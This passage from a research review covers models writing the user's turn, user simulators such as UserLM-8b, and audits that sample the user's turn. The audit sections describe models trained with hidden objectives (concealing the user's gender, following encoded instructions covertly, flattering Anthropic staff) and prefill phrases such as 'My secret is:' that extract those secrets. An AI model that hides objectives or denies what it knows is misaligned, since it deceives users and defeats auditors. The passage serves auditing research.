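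Training can change the follow-up rate much more. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on about 5,000 conversations about competition maths. Its follow-up rate on IFBench rose from 1% to 48%, even though the training scored only the assistant's turns and not the user's messages.

The fine-tuned model also became worse at maths, with accuracy on GSM8K falling from 62.9% to 40.3%. This may explain some of the increase in follow-ups, since poor answers give a user more to object to. It can't be the whole explanation, because follow-ups also rose from 36.7% to 54.4% in the health conversations, where the model didn't write the answers. The most likely cause is that the model had been trained on many conversations in which users replied. The ability to react therefore seems to depend on whether a model's training contained long conversations, rather than being fixed.

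### Models trained to write as users

To test chatbots with realistic users, researchers usually tell an assistant model to play one. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) compared this method with a model trained specifically for the job. They trained Llama 3 base models on 343,951 real conversations from WildChat to predict the person's messages instead of the assistant's. Their larger model, UserLM-8b, receives a short summary of what the user wants and can end the conversation with a special token, which an ordinary chat template doesn't give the user.

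Their first measure was perplexity on real users' messages:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where N is the number of tokens. Lower values mean better predictions. Without a summary of the user's goal, UserLM-8b scored 5.60 on WildChat conversations held out from training, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 26.19. These correspond to average token probabilities (geometric means) of about 18% and 4%.

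This is useful evidence about Magpie because Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the Magpie-Air queries. A model of the same size can predict real users far better, so Llama's assistant version misses a lot about how people write. The WildChat comparison favours UserLM-8b because it was trained on other WildChat conversations, but UserLM-8b also did better on a separate collection, PRISM, by 14.92 to 40.25 (lower is better). The scores cover later messages as well as opening ones.

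Naous and colleagues then compared what the models wrote when playing users.

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages (%) | 66.10 | 74.42 | 94.55 | 94.01 |
| Words copied from the summary of the goal (%) | 9.66 | 7.68 | 2.69 | 1.68 |
| Accuracy in ending conversations (F1 score, out of 100) | 15.31 | 1.38 | 63.54 | – |
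| Likelihood of human authorship, from an AI detector (%) | 0.04 | 3.31 | 80.21 | 90.15 |
| Keeps to the user's role (%) | 80.20 | 38.85 | 93.95 | – |
| Keeps to the user's goal (%) | 88.70 | 70.95 | 94.65 | – |

The role test is the most relevant to whether a model writing the user's turn is still acting as an assistant. In this test, a user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. Someone who needed the answer would have trouble giving it, but GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer in about 61% of cases. In the goal test, the assistant proposes a different subject, and GPT-4o, again playing the user, often went along with it.

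The paper's abstract concludes that better assistants make worse simulators, but its discussion claims only that stronger assistants aren't necessarily better simulators. The table supports only the weaker claim. GPT-4o beats GPT-4o-mini on three of the six measures, although the paper's text counts only two. GPT-4o is much worse at staying in the user's role and ending conversations, but its messages are more varied.

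These results also don't transfer directly to Magpie. GPT-4o is a hosted model, so it presumably wrote its "user" messages in the assistant's turn, following instructions to act as a user. Magpie samples from the user's turn, where the model might write less like an assistant. Running the same AI detector on raw Magpie queries would help show whether it does, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

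Prompted simulators usually start with more information than Magpie provides. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares models including GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3, each playing either "a human user" or a person suited to the scenario, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes. A bare template gives no goal or persona, so any consistency in its user must come from the messages already written.

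### A harder user for GPT-4o

Naous and colleagues also had the simulators bring 65 maths and programming tasks to GPT-4o, with ten conversations per task. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

They attribute the fall to more realistic behaviour. UserLM-8b revealed information at an uneven pace and varied the wording of its requests more. Its conversations averaged 2.1 to 6.7 turns depending on the task, compared with 4.0 to 5.4 when GPT-4o simulated the user. An assistant that handles clear, cooperative users may well struggle with people who explain themselves badly.

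But some of the 17-point drop, from 74.6% to 57.4%, may come from UserLM-8b making the task harder or describing it less completely. It covered less of the required information than the other simulators and was far more likely to add demands of its own (43.8%, against 1.1% for GPT-4o's user). Some of these demands named the function that the assistant should write or banned particular tools, which could make a correct solution harder to produce or check. The researchers didn't have people attempt the same tasks, so the lower score isn't necessarily closer to what GPT-4o would get with real users.

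Their other results support a distinction between the user and assistant roles. UserLMs predicted people's messages better when training started from a base model than when it started from an assistant. The researchers suggest that assistant training moves a model away from the way people write. If post-training had given the assistant a good model of its users, the assistant should have been the better starting point.

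### Audits through the user's turn

Sampling the user's turn can still reveal a lot about a model's training. Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed this method in 2025 for auditing models with hidden objectives. They reasoned that a model trained to keep a secret as the assistant might not keep it when writing as the user.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three kinds of secret. One model gave advice that assumed the user was a woman (or a man, in another version) but denied knowing the user's gender. Another followed encoded instructions in its prompt without disclosing them, and a third gave hints about a secret word that it would not say.

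In one prompt, the assistant has refused to reveal its secret and invited the user to guess. The user's reply begins "Yes, it's:", and the model completes it. Using such completions, a second model identified the secret more than 90% of the time for gender and for the encoded instructions. The method worked poorly for the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that word, but results improved when the researchers asked for it in another language.

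The model can use facts from its assistant training when it writes as the user. Starting the assistant's reply with "My secret is:" worked about as well on the same two tasks, so the model's use of these facts as the user doesn't show that only the assistant character keeps secrets. The supplied opening words may matter more than the role. A real user wouldn't normally know the assistant's secret, so the method's success also counts against treating the two roles as separate minds with separate knowledge.

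In the context of simulated survey respondents, *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) uses "knowledge leakage" for cases in which facts that a described person couldn't know affect the answers a model gives as that person. The paper proposes testing for this by comparing a persona's rating of a real item with its rating of an invented one. The same concern applies to self-generated queries, since a model that writes a question often knows the answer and may include details that a person who needed help would leave out.

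*AuditBench* is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An automated investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation, and adding plain user-turn sampling didn't help. The rate rose to 53.2% when an auxiliary model wrote many different prompts for the sampling and returned all the results together. The improvement was mostly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it.

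The researchers trained models to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and to treat everyone else normally. When such a model wrote the user's turn, it wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the model treated staff from different AI companies, and the investigator found the trained behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on a version trained with example conversations.

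That version's training computed the loss only on the assistant's messages, so the invented users came either from text excluded from the loss or from clues in the assistant's replies. In both cases, they reflect the fine-tuning examples more than any realistic expectation about who uses chatbots. This supports the prompt-pattern reading, though the auxiliary model's prompts may also have influenced which users appeared.

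### Recognising text in the assistant's voice

If the assistant does write in the user's place, the model might treat that text as its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied a related effect using entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v

where p_v is the probability of token v. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text. The higher value is equivalent to choosing among about six equally likely tokens, while the lower one is close to certainty.

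Asvin G. and Lindsey then gave the model replies that it and four other models had written to 20 prompts. They placed each reply in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and outside any template. In all three positions, the model was most certain when reading its own text, and the effect was largest in the assistant's turn. The base model showed no such difference. They interpret this as implicit recognition, although familiarity with a style could produce much of this pattern without any notion of self.

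Their comparison of training stages is more relevant to the displaced-assistant reading. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning produced the effect only in the assistant's turn. After direct preference optimisation, it also appeared in the user's turn, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. Later training may therefore make the model more likely to write assistant-style text even under a user header, which would help explain why gpt-oss continues its answers there.

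The evidence is indirect because the model was reading answers to prompts, not writing its own queries. For a more direct test, researchers could have each published OLMo 3 checkpoint write a second user message after the same set of answers, then count repeated prompts, continued answers and genuine follow-ups. If continued answers became more common after preference optimisation, the model would be writing more often as the assistant in the user's turn. If repeated prompts remained the most common result at every checkpoint, self-recognition would have little to do with what the model writes there.
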